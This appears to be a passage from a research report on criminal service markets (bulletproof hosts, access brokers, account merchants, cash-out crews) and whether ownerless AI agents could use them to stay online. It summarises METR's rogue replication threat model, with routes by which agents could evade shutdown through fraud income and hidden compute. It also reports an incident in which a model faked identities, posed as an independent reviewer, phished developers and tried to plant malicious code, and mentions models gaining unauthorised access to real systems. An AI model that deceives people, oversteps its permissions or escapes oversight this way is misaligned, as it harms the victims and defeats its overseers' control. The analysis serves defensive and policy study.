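People have solved CAPTCHAs for software for about twenty years, and their trade began to decline only when machines could do the work cheaply. Other services that sell a skill to agents may also last for some time after a model first matches the skill in a test, until the model can do the work for less than people charge.

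## Bulletproof hosting and computing power for agents

An agent that has an account and a way past the CAPTCHA still needs a computer to run on, and somebody can switch that computer off. Criminal websites have the same weakness, so their operators rent from bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints. An agent with no accountable owner might look for a similar supplier. It is more likely to find one if ignoring complaints is profitable, and the seized records of one bulletproof host show unusually clearly whether it is.

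### What a tolerant host sells

When a rented server sends spam or displays a fake bank page, victims and security groups complain to the hosting company. An ordinary host warns the customer, and suspends the server if nothing changes. It has little reason to ignore complaints, because one server may bring in $100 a month, while a reputation for ignoring them can get the host's whole network blocked. Customers pay a bulletproof host to delay suspension. It leaves complaints unanswered while the customer's site stays online, and it may help the customer move to a new address.

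Bulletproof hosts do not ignore every abuse report. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) studied records that Dutch investigators copied in a 2020 raid on a host with a reputation for abuse. The company received 1.3 million abuse reports over nine years, and the researchers could link only 2.6% of them to a warning to the customer. For copyright complaints, which made up most of the total, the figure was 0.4%.

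The company took much more notice of Spamhaus, an organisation whose blocklist many e-mail services use to reject messages. When Spamhaus reported a server that controlled a botnet, the company warned the customer 84% of the time. It had learned to take Spamhaus seriously in 2011, when Spamhaus listed all of its addresses and thousands of its other customers could no longer send e-mail. It also responded to a network partner that could disconnect it, and to pressure from the government. It usually did not act on complaints from individual victims. Bijmans and colleagues found little sign that the company had set out to help criminals. It did the minimum needed to protect its own business, and its customers benefited from its indifference to people who couldn't hurt that business.

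### Inside MaxiDed

MaxiDed, the host that Noroozian and colleagues studied, went further and openly advertised which kinds of abuse it allowed. It sold from an ordinary public website. Dutch and Thai police took it down in May 2018 and seized records covering more than seven years, during which it took in $3.4 million.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants listed servers from lawful hosting companies, which usually didn't know what the servers were for. It owned no network itself. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company and MaxiDed kept 20%. Customers thought they were dealing only with MaxiDed. The five most important sellers, including MaxiDed, used 394 lawful hosting companies in total.

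Permission for abusive activity added surprisingly little to the price of a server. The median price of a physical server was $95 a month without permission and $146 with it. For a virtual server, which is a share of a physical one, it was $25 without and $35 with. The riskiest uses cost more, as the table shows. Each row gives the most serious activity that a package allowed.

| Most serious activity allowed | Median price per month | Median rental period | Servers cut off early | Median days lost when cut off |
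| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Private connections, servers for downloading | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, fake pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for weak machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking the source of traffic, usually for attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

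Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the lawful host shut down their server, so they carried most of the risk. Those with the riskiest plans rented for a month at a time and treated the servers as disposable. MaxiDed charged extra for help, in one case a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. Noroozian and colleagues therefore think "bulletproof" is the wrong word for this business, which sold permission and easy replacement more than protection.

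MaxiDed also made little money. It cleared about $280,000 in seven years, before paying for staff, offices and equipment, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its owners had run up an unpaid bill of about $400,000 for servers used by their own file-sharing site, a major hub for child sexual abuse material. Even if they had paid it, MaxiDed would have cleared only about $680,000. The file-sharing site made $4.4 million, so MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than for its own profits.

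MaxiDed's weak point was the platform itself, because even a modest rise in costs might have wiped out its thin margins. Fifteen lawful hosts supplied half the servers sold, but merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. Two merchants supplied 89% of the packages that permitted abuse, but nobody outside the company could have identified them. Payment firms had been a choke point until MaxiDed began taking cryptocurrencies. Demand was also limited, as only about a fifth of the packages that permitted abuse ever found a buyer.

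### Sanctions, seizures and what customers did next

Governments have acted against several bulletproof hosts since the start of 2025. The US Treasury sanctioned one in February of that year, another in July and a third in November. The Treasury said the host sanctioned in July had then used another company to move its infrastructure and hide the connection, and it sanctioned that company in November too.

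A federal grand jury in Ohio has since indicted three Russian nationals and the hosting services they ran. Prosecutors connect the services to attacks on banks, hospitals and others that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. Governments have also acted against related services. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) reports that in July the U.S. sanctioned a VPN provider that hid its customers' locations, two months after European police took down its infrastructure.

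The largest recent case is Virtualine, whose domain US authorities seized in October 2026. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), links the site to money laundering and sexual images of minors. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the company had received almost a fifth of the illicit inflows that researchers had tracked so far that year.

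Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, describes how the host Virtualine handled complaints. In January, authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia, a US child-protection centre and a victim's lawyer wrote to Virtualine about a forum selling sexual images of minors. Prosecutors allege that Virtualine did not cut the forum off. The seizure came nine months later, a long delay for a customer to get for the price of a server. A host that loses its web address also loses the site where it advertises, but it may still have its machines.

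There are few good measurements of how fast customers move after such a case. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, describes hosts that spread their servers across mainstream providers and reappear elsewhere after a block, but it gives no timings. The MaxiDed records are probably the best source. Customers with the riskiest uses typically lost six days of rent when a lawful host cut them off, and they were planning to move within about a month anyway. The company that Bijmans and colleagues studied was still in business in 2025, five years after the raid.

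Some hosts that resist outside pressure are not criminal. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* covers the seizure of a server from Autistici/Inventati, a provider with roots in Italian activism. The seizure raised questions about how far US sanctions should reach into Europe. Such hosts may have principled reasons for being slow to shut customers down, and a tolerant host for agents could make the same arguments.

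### What an agent with no owner would have to rent

Most agents today are programs on ordinary computers that send requests to a model company and carry out the replies. Such a program would fit on a $35 virtual server, so an existing bulletproof host could keep it online. But the model company can close the agent's account, and far fewer companies supply frontier models than servers. The agent therefore needs a tolerant model supplier more than a tolerant host, unless somebody sells it a series of stolen accounts.

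An agent escapes that dependence only if it has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. These could be published by the model's developer or stolen. The agent then needs processors that can run the model, storage for the weights and its own records, a way to keep paying the rent, and a provider that won't disconnect it. It also needs a spare copy somewhere else, because an agent with no owner has nobody to restart it, unlike a website, which its owner can restore from a laptop.

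The processors are the expensive part. Suppose an advanced AI chip rents for $2 an hour. A server with eight of them then costs about $11,500 a month, around 80 times the median price of a physical server on which MaxiDed permitted abuse. MaxiDed's revenue in its best year would have covered the rent on only five such servers for a year. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a model whose weights fill five terabytes needs at least eight of these servers working together, at about $92,000 a month.

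These sums overstate the cost in some cases, because one server can run many copies of an agent at once and a small model can run on a gaming card. The agent still has to earn the rent. The winner of AI Digest's T-shirt contest made $126 in about three weeks, enough to rent the cheaper setup for about eight hours. Newer agents would presumably do better, but Luna's San Francisco shop was losing money in 2026.

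Advanced chips are also harder to replace than ordinary servers. MaxiDed's merchants could treat hundreds of lawful hosts as interchangeable, which gave their customers much of their resilience. Fewer companies rent out advanced chips, and fewer still have large clusters of them. If one company disconnects an agent, the next may have no free capacity, or may require a long contract and a deposit. An eight-chip server is much easier to find than a cluster, so agents that can manage with a smaller model have more companies to rent from.

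In one respect, though, agents are easier to host than websites. A phishing page has to be public, so anybody can find the address and complain. The machine that runs a model need not have any contact with victims, who see only the e-mail account or server used to contact them. The company renting out the chips might therefore never hear a complaint, and could keep the agent running without knowingly tolerating abuse, as long as it didn't look into what its customers were doing. Complaint systems, which Bijmans and colleagues found weak even for visible abuse, can do little here, so checks on who is paying and on what large customers use the chips for matter more.

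### METR on rogue replication

METR calls this danger rogue replication, which it defines as AI systems becoming able to avoid being shut down and to acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people. In 2024, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* examined how agents might do this on a large scale and found no decisive barrier.

METR calculated that agents with 5% of the market for business e-mail compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager to redirect a company's payments, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the prices assumed above, $200 million would rent about 1,400 eight-chip servers. Agents are not legal entities, so METR expected them to have trouble buying data-centre chips in their own names, but it thought basic identity checks would not stop them for long. It also considered gaming cards, which it estimated made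 up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models. After speaking with experts, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of a scattered network of small clusters from the authorities.

That plan doesn't use a bulletproof host. The agents stay online by hiding and spreading out, much as MaxiDed's customers relied on cheap replacements. The least certain step is the 5% figure, which is meant to illustrate scale, not to forecast income. The agents would compete with human fraudsters who can use the same models and already have bank accounts. They would also lose part of their income converting it into money that a chip provider accepts.

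METR nevertheless gave rogue replication a lower priority in its own testing. It was unsure whether agents would spread on a large scale. It also pointed out that an AI system might cause some kinds of catastrophe without a large population of rogue copies, so a test for replication could miss the more important danger.

METR's later assessments were reassuring for a while. In late 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection raised that task length to about 13 hours by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication. An agent would have to work reliably while fraud teams and police tried to catch it, and agents that did well on coding tests were still making disastrous mistakes when they stocked a vending machine. METR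 called the threat "very unlikely" for the next six months if progress stayed on trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

Much of that reassurance is now out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside four leading AI companies. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months. These agents would have been using computers their developers already owned, so the finding is weak evidence about whether they could rent chips elsewhere.

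By June, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. This result comes from a different set of tasks, and it doesn't show that agents can fool a fraud team. But the argument from late 2025 rested partly on agents failing at much shorter software tasks, and that part no longer holds. The rest of the argument is that agents have difficulty paying, proving an identity and staying hidden, and other people can sell them help with all three.

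### Rules on renting chips from afar

Governments have begun to regulate who can rent advanced chips, though for other reasons. A US rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by using data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule still applies after the first sale, so a data centre that later takes on such a customer can also be covered. Data centres already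 serving such a customer have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a large customer across several buildings.

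An agent renting eight chips, or even 64, falls far below the threshold. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, which an agent with no owner doesn't have. The rule was not written for this problem and won't solve it. It may help indirectly, because large providers now have a stronger reason to identify their customers, and the systems they build to do so could also catch other customers nobody can identify. A provider that breaks the rule also risks losing its supply of chips, a risk MaxiDed's merchants never faced. But the rule also scraps most of an earlier rule that placed export controls on some model weights.

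### How close is a tolerant host for agents?

Lawful customers also want agents that run day and night, and Andon Labs' Pion platform is an early product for them. These customers have little use for a bulletproof host, since they can identify themselves and will rarely attract complaints. But they will pay for convenience: servers that an agent can order by itself, rent that renews automatically, and a new machine when one fails. A tolerant reseller could then resell the finished product without asking who owns the agent, much as MaxiDed's merchants did with ordinary servers.

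Hosts that tolerate abuse already rent out the kind of small server that runs an agent's program. A reseller that rents out single eight-chip servers with few questions asked seems likely to appear soon, perhaps within a year or two. Its first customers would probably be people who run agents for fraud and want to stay anonymous. An agent with no owner could later buy the same service, if it could pay. A host that knowingly keeps large clusters running for ownerless agents seems much further off. It would need scarce chips, hundreds of thousands of dollars in rent and suppliers who don't ask what the chips are for, and its customers may not exist yet. The bulletproof host MaxiDed barely made money, even with thousands of paying customers and servers that cost a hundredth as much.

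The forecast would look too cautious if resellers started to advertise chips for agents without an owner, as MaxiDed listed 12 kinds of permitted abuse. It would be stronger evidence if anonymous customers paid more than identified ones for the same chips, because they would be paying for the provider's tolerance. Blocklists could also begin to include chip providers that ignore reports about runaway agents, though this would require someone to be sending those reports. The clearest sign would be an account in the next set of seized records that kept renewing its servers after the person who opened it had gone.

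## Initial access brokers and the supply of accounts and identities to agents

An agent that has a model and a server usually still needs accounts of its own, and if its task is criminal, it may also need a way into somebody else's network. Criminals have long bought both. Initial access brokers sell entry to other people's systems, and account merchants register accounts in bulk under invented names to sell.

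### Why breaking in became a separate job

A ransomware attack starts with a break-in to a company's network. Someone then has to spread through the network, lock the files and negotiate the ransom. Intruders try many targets and break into whichever they can, so in one week they may get access to the networks of a dentist, a town council and a car-parts maker. Extortion takes longer, and it makes money only when the victim can pay and can't work without the files. A good intruder therefore finds more openings than one crew can use, and a crew that did its own searching would leave many of the openings it found unused.

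Access can also stop working at any time, because the victim may change a password or fix the flaw. An intruder who can't exploit it quickly is better off selling it, even for much less than it might eventually earn. Selling also means the intruder doesn't have to deal with the victim.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that access brokers received about $14 million in 2025 and that victims paid about $820 million in ransoms, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Brokers therefore received less than two cents for every dollar of ransom. The comparison is rough because, as Chainalysis says in a passage quoted by BeInCrypto, brokers also sell to each other and to criminals with other aims, and some attacks start without a broker. But payments to brokers tend to surge about 30 days before ransom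 payments and leaks of victims' data do, as one would expect if crews buy access and use it within weeks.

Crews may depend heavily on brokers even though brokers receive a small share of the money. Suppose a crew pays $439 for entry, the average price in 2026, and only one purchase in ten leads to a completed attack. In 2025, 28% of victims paid, and the median payment was $59,565. If that payment is typical, each purchase brings in about $1,670 on average, nearly four times its price. The crew has other costs, but it could probably pay more than brokers charge. Competition among brokers seems to keep the price down.

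Ransomware groups may also be growing more dependent on brokers. Chainalysis reports that police action against several large gangs has split the ransomware business into smaller, independent groups, which are presumably less able to employ their own intruders.

### Cheap entry and expensive entry

The $439 average comes from the security company Darkweb IQ, which put the price at about $1,400 in 2023. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average of $671 for 2025 and mentions "premium" access to large enterprises as a separate class. The security company Rapid7 reports a much higher average starting price of $113,275 on five forums, where it counted 530 sale threads in six months.

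The gap is too wide for the prices to be for the same goods. Sellers in Rapid7's sample said their victims had average revenue of $3.2 billion, though brokers look up revenue figures themselves and have good reason to exaggerate them. The prices are also asking prices, and a few very high ones can pull up an average. Even so, the market probably has two parts. One sells ordinary access in bulk, and the other sells access to a particular large company to the few crews able to extort it. The second kind of access has higher asset specificity, so an average across both is a poor guide to what any buyer will pay.

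Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in price to an oversupply of cheap access that buyers can do little with. Chainalysis points to AI and to infostealer malware, which copies the logins and browser data saved on a computer.

### From an infected computer to a single account

*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) traces stolen logins through this trade. Software developers rent out infostealers for $125 to $200 a month. Their customers infect computers, often through phishing e-mails or pirated software, and pass the victims' data to a wholesaler. The wholesaler sells access to each victim, and retailers then sell individual accounts.

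The wholesaler in the study was Genesis Market, whose domain the FBI seized in April 2023. It sold a victim's logins together with a copy of the browser session. The researchers collected about half a million of its listings and found a median price of $5. The price rose by about five cents for each additional service the victim used and did not depend on the victim's country. In a separate sample of 599 advertisements for single accounts, the median price was $7.

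The average Genesis victim had logins for 48 services. At $5 per victim, each login costs the retailer about ten cents. Retailers can charge $7 for one because they have checked that it works and found a buyer. They can't expect to sell all 48, since many will be out of date or for sites no buyer wants.

Nurmi and colleagues also show a connection between the stages that earlier research had mostly inferred. Of 2,116 Genesis victims who used an unusual combination of websites, they found 106 in data that infostealer operators had dumped online. The matching rule was strict, so the real overlap must be larger.

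Later evidence gives little support to their view that the wholesaler was the weakest link because so much access passed through one marketplace. The price of access to companies kept falling after the seizure, and infostealer data still feeds the trade. This evidence is indirect, since corporate access is a different product from consumer logins, but a lasting shortage would have been surprising if new wholesalers could take over the business.

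### Accounts made for sale

The owner of a stolen account may want it back, a problem that account merchants avoid by registering new accounts. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) describe buying 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account, and 90% of orders arrived within three days.

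The researchers used the accounts they had bought to train a program to recognise others registered by the same merchants, and it found several million in a year of Twitter registrations. In the months when they were active, the 27 merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. Together they earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from the year's accounts.

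Twitter then disabled 95% of these accounts. MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) quotes Chris Grier, one of the researchers, as saying that this did not seem to affect the cost at all. But 90% of the accounts that the team bought immediately afterwards were already suspended. If the merchant didn't replace those, a buyer paying four cents per account paid 40 cents for each one that worked. List prices can therefore hide the effect of a crackdown, at least for a while.

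Buyers also had to worry about the sellers. Somebody logged back in to about 10% of the purchased accounts, and the sellers resold 6% of them to other customers.

In the same study, accounts with a confirmed e-mail address or phone number cost more. Twitter accounts cost $30 per 1,000 without a confirmed e-mail address and $47 with one. Facebook accounts cost about ten cents each without a confirmed phone number and 45 cents to $1.50 with one, although the researchers didn't test whether the Facebook accounts were genuine.

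The effect of a phone check can wear off, as it did at Google. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, the slides of a talk by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, lists phone-verified Google accounts at $85 to $500 per 1,000 and puts the price of phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of others. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) found that prices for the Google accounts dropped by 30% to 40% as merchants turned to free internet phone numbers. Prices went back up after Google penalised the phone companies that merchants abused most. Passing the check cost only as much as the cheapest phone number Google would accept. The slides recommend watching black-market prices for early signs that a defence is failing, and a regulator could do the same with prices for the things agents lack.

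### Mailboxes and phone numbers for agents

Lawful companies now sell agents some of the inputs that account merchants had to collect. AgentMail, a San Francisco startup, provides mailboxes that software can open and use on its own. The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026) describes slow progress after the company's launch in August 2025. In late January 2026, OpenClaw, a platform for running AI agents around the clock on one's own computer, suddenly became popular. AgentMail's users tripled that week and quadrupled the following month, which would be about a twelvefold increase. By March, its chief executive, Haakam Aujla, counted tens of thousands of human users, hundreds of thousands of agents and more than 500 business customers.

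AgentMail says that some agents found it through a web search and opened mailboxes without a developer being involved. If so, the agents chose their own supplier, though presumably because somebody had given them a task that needed e-mail. AgentMail has since added a way for agents to sign up directly.

Aujla argues that e-mail already serves as identity on the internet, so an agent with an address can use almost any existing software service. That is plausible for services that only send a confirmation link. But an address seems to prove little, since confirming one added less than two cents to the price of an account in the Twitter market. A site can use the address to contact the account holder again, but not to identify them. An e-mail address therefore helps an agent gain access to services but does almost nothing for its standing.

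AgentMail limits each agent's mailbox to ten outgoing e-mails a day until a person verifies it. The company also watches for bounced messages and unusual activity, and checks a sample of new accounts for sensitive keywords. The limit should make bulk spam unattractive, as long as the company notices when one customer opens many mailboxes. It is less useful against invoice fraud, where one message to the right accountant may be enough. The limit may be most useful because it requires any agent that sends a lot of e-mail to have a person who will vouch for it.

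AgentPhone, founded in 2026, does the same for phone numbers. *Phone Numbers for AI Agents*, the company's description on the site of its investor Y Combinator, argues that agents without a number "lack identity". Inkbox bundles e-mail, phone, iMessage, a permanent internet address and an encrypted password store. *Give your AI agents email, phone, iMessage and an internet address*, also on Y Combinator's site, explains that the founders' own agents kept needing confirmation e-mails and login codes, and that the founders had been stitching together separate services built for people. Inkbox reduces the transaction costs of combining parts that were all already on sale, which is often how a new kind of supplier gets started.

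Y Combinator has backed all three companies, so their number may partly reflect one investor's enthusiasm. AgentMail's growth is better evidence of demand, although the growth figures come from the company itself.

A phone number may also be of limited use to an agent. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that companies can buy virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand, and that many platforms have learned to recognise and block them. If platforms block agents' numbers too, an agent could ring a plumber but still fail phone verification when opening a social media account.

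### Stolen access to models and cloud computers

An agent whose model supplier has closed its account could use someone else's account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that markets for resold accounts have kept expanding since late 2024. It describes fraudulent e-mail accounts as the gateway to most other services, including cloud computing, payment processors and AI platforms. Infostealers, which copy a victim's saved logins, are another likely source of accounts. Researchers have measured the resale of stolen model access much less thoroughly than the trade in social media accounts, so the size of the market for stolen model access is uncertain.

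Unlike film subscriptions, model and cloud accounts are often billed by use, so a thief can raise the owner's bill. Suppose an agent uses $100 of computing a day on a stolen account. A company that spends thousands a day might not notice for weeks, but a hobbyist would probably see the bill or hit a spending limit within days. Buyers will therefore probably pay most for the accounts of large customers, and agents that use more computing will need replacement accounts sooner.

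That makes stolen access a poor basis for an agent that has to stay online indefinitely. The agent could lose its model at any moment, and the model's provider can look for the same pattern of requests moving from one account to the next. Someone running a three-day fraud has less to worry about, because they can treat each account as disposable, as MaxiDed's customers could with the riskiest servers they rented.

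### An agent that made its own accounts

Agents may not buy accounts at all. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a security challenge in simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

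In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It opened an account and proposed the change, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved of it. Willison's (2026) blog post, also called *Incident Report*, reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second opinion so that the two would not look coordinated. The model also e-mailed the project's developers under invented names, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

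Nobody gave Mythos 5 its false identities, whereas three years earlier METR's testers had given GPT-4 a false name, a phone number and an e-mail address before it tried to hire a worker.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Faulty instructions in some runs also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI can't be sure when the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The conditions make the test a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary agents will invent people, but it plainly shows that Mythos 5 could open an account without buying one.

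The accounts did not achieve the agent's goal. A member of the public identified the malware, the project's maintainer refused the code, and GitHub later helped remove what the agent had left behind. A new account has no history, so what it says is weak evidence, and agreement from a second new account adds little.

The test also showed that agents can get accounts without buying them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If agents commonly shared accounts like this, fewer would need to buy them. But a platform that caught one agent could close the shared account to all of them, so an agent with much to lose has a reason to get its own.

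### What an agent can make and what it must buy

| What the agent needs | Can it make this itself? | What a seller can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An e-mail address | Yes, where providers accept agents | Convenience and large numbers |
| A new account on a lightly checked site | Often | Speed, if it needs thousands |
| A phone number | No, a phone company must issue it | The number, or a single code sent to it |
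| An account with a long history | Only by waiting | Time already spent |
| Entry to another organisation's system | Increasingly | A choice of victims, available immediately |
| A verified legal identity | No | A person or company that will stand behind it, or a stolen identity |

Accounts with a history may well be sold even when agents are very capable, because greater capability doesn't make an account age faster. Merchants selling Twitter accounts advertised "pre-aged" ones in 2012 and typically held them for about a month before sale. An agent could age its own spare accounts if its owner planned ahead, but one that has just lost its account can't wait and will probably find sellers.

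Agents seem more likely to take over the work of initial access brokers than to become their best customers, because the main obstacle to breaking into systems is skill, and agents are gaining it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three earlier incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The price of ordinary access will therefore probably keep falling. Brokers could still make money from a ready stock of access to large companies, since even a skilled agent needs time to find a particular kind of victim.

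Legal identity is the hardest to replace, because an agent can't create a government register entry to match an invented name. It has to use a real person's identity, whether an employer provides it openly, somebody passes the identity check for a fee, or a thief supplies the documents. An agent usually also needs a real person's identity to get a bank account or payment card under its own control.

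### What stricter checks do to the price

Researchers at Cambridge track what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

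The cost of verifying an account depends on how often a provider's numbers work as well as on their price. In attempts to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged 26 cents, a successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference is due to the use of physical SIM cards, which platforms find harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

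Strict rules in one country raise the price only for buyers who need a number from that country. WhatsApp and Telegram display the number, so an account meant to look Japanese needs a Japanese one. A Facebook account registered in one country can be used in another, so its buyer can choose the country where numbers are cheapest. After Russia banned registration by third parties, sellers suspended sales of Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

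Sellers also spread the cost of each card over many accounts. In October 2025 police in several European countries broke up a network that supplied phone numbers for fraud. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* (2025) reports that they seized 40,000 active SIM cards and linked the network to more than 3,200 cases. The total in TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts* works out to more than 1,200 accounts for each seized card, although the network must have used other cards before these. A rule that makes SIM cards more expensive will therefore add little to the price of each account unless platforms also limit how often a number can be reused.

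High prices mainly deter people who need accounts in bulk. 10,000 verifications cost $1,000 at the British price and $49,300 at the Japanese price, which could ruin a spammer. But an agent running one shop or committing one careful fraud may need only one phone number, and a price of about $5 won't stop it. The winner of AI Digest's T-shirt contest could have paid that out of its $126.

Stolen accounts limit what any check at registration can achieve. Once a convincing new account costs more than a stolen one, buyers have a reason to switch. Nurmi and colleagues found that stolen accounts had a median price of $7. The owner may recover a stolen account, but it comes with a history and a real name. Sites that tighten sign-up checks should therefore expect more attacks on existing customers, and would also need stronger checks at login.

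## Cash-out crews and payment services for agents

Criminals can buy logins, servers and phone numbers in bulk, but they can't spend what they steal until it reaches an account or wallet they control. A bank or exchange along the way usually asks for identification, which makes cash-out the bottleneck in much cybercrime. Since 2025 companies have made it easy for AI agents to pay for things, but agents, too, need somebody's identity to turn their earnings into ordinary money.

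### Why stolen value is hard to spend

A thief can store thousands of stolen logins, but accounts to receive the stolen money are much harder to get. Each one needs a real person's name on it, and the bank closes it after noticing what the account is for. Suppose a thief could take $500 from each of 1,000 bank accounts, and each receiving account can take in $5,000 before the bank closes it. The thief needs 100 receiving accounts to collect all $500,000. With only ten, the thief gets $50,000 and has no use for the other 900 logins. Banks can also reverse some transfers if the victim complains in time.

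Ransomware crews avoid part of this problem because victims pay them in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse those payments. The crews still have to convert the cryptocurrency before they can buy most things. Cash-out brought in far more revenue than any other component on the anonymous markets, though much of that revenue came from card data.

Money mules receive stolen money in accounts under their own names and pass it on, usually for a share of it. Some know the money is stolen, while others think they have found a job processing payments. Either way, investigators who follow the money tend to reach the mule first. Exchangers swap one kind of money for another, such as cryptocurrency for cash, for a fee. Many are lawful businesses that check their customers, but cash-out crews depend on exchangers that skip those checks.

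A mule or exchanger can keep the money, and the thief can't sue to get it back. Guarantee markets developed to deal with this by providing escrow and taking deposits from merchants, as the malware forum did.

The largest guarantor that authorities have acted against was Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language market on the messaging service Telegram where merchants sold laundering and other services to scam operations. Telegram closed the market's channels in May 2025. That month FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, proposed cutting off the market's parent company, Huione Group of Cambodia, from the US financial system, and it finalized the measure in October. FinCEN found that the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Many merchants moved to a rival market in which Huione had a stake, and that market stopped trading through its public Telegram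 groups in January 2026. The merchants' quick move suggests that one guarantor can replace another, at least while merchants still have bank accounts and exchangers.

### Following the money from spam

Thomas and colleagues took their survey's finding about three banks and 95% of spam from *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. The study traced spam from the e-mail to the delivered goods to look for the step that criminals would find hardest to replace.

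Researchers gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites, recorded who had registered and hosted them, and grouped the shops by the sales organisation behind them. The shops sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders. In a card payment, the shop's bank has to identify itself to the buyer's bank, so the company that had issued the researchers' cards could tell them which banks had received the money.

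The team had payment data for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. When the team weighted the shops by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks accounted for more than 95% of the total, and one in Azerbaijan accounted for more than 60%.

Other steps were concentrated too. A single company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses. But a spammer could buy a new address for less than a dollar and choose from about 900 registrars and thousands of hosting companies. A new merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, required days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no middleman who would supply one in under five days. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

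The 95% figure depends on the assumption that all shops in one sales organisation used the same bank. The purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions. The figure also measures advertising rather than sales, and a heavily advertised shop may sell little. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the few banks involved, an idea that was untested at the time.

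### What happened when brands complained

A partial test came soon afterwards, when owners of counterfeited brands began making their own test purchases and reporting the shops to the card networks, which could fine the shops' banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, who were already buying from the same kinds of seller, obtained data on about 170 of these complaints for *Priceless* (2012).

Over two years the team tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales organisations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The team then looked at merchant accounts that had dropped out of use and checked what happened on its next purchase from the same seller.

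| Next purchase from the same seller | Accounts without complaints (185) | Accounts with complaints (48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints got accounts closed, nearly always within 30 days, and usually forced the seller to find another bank. Banks commonly hold back about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that loses its account may also lose this money, which in many cases is more than $1 million.

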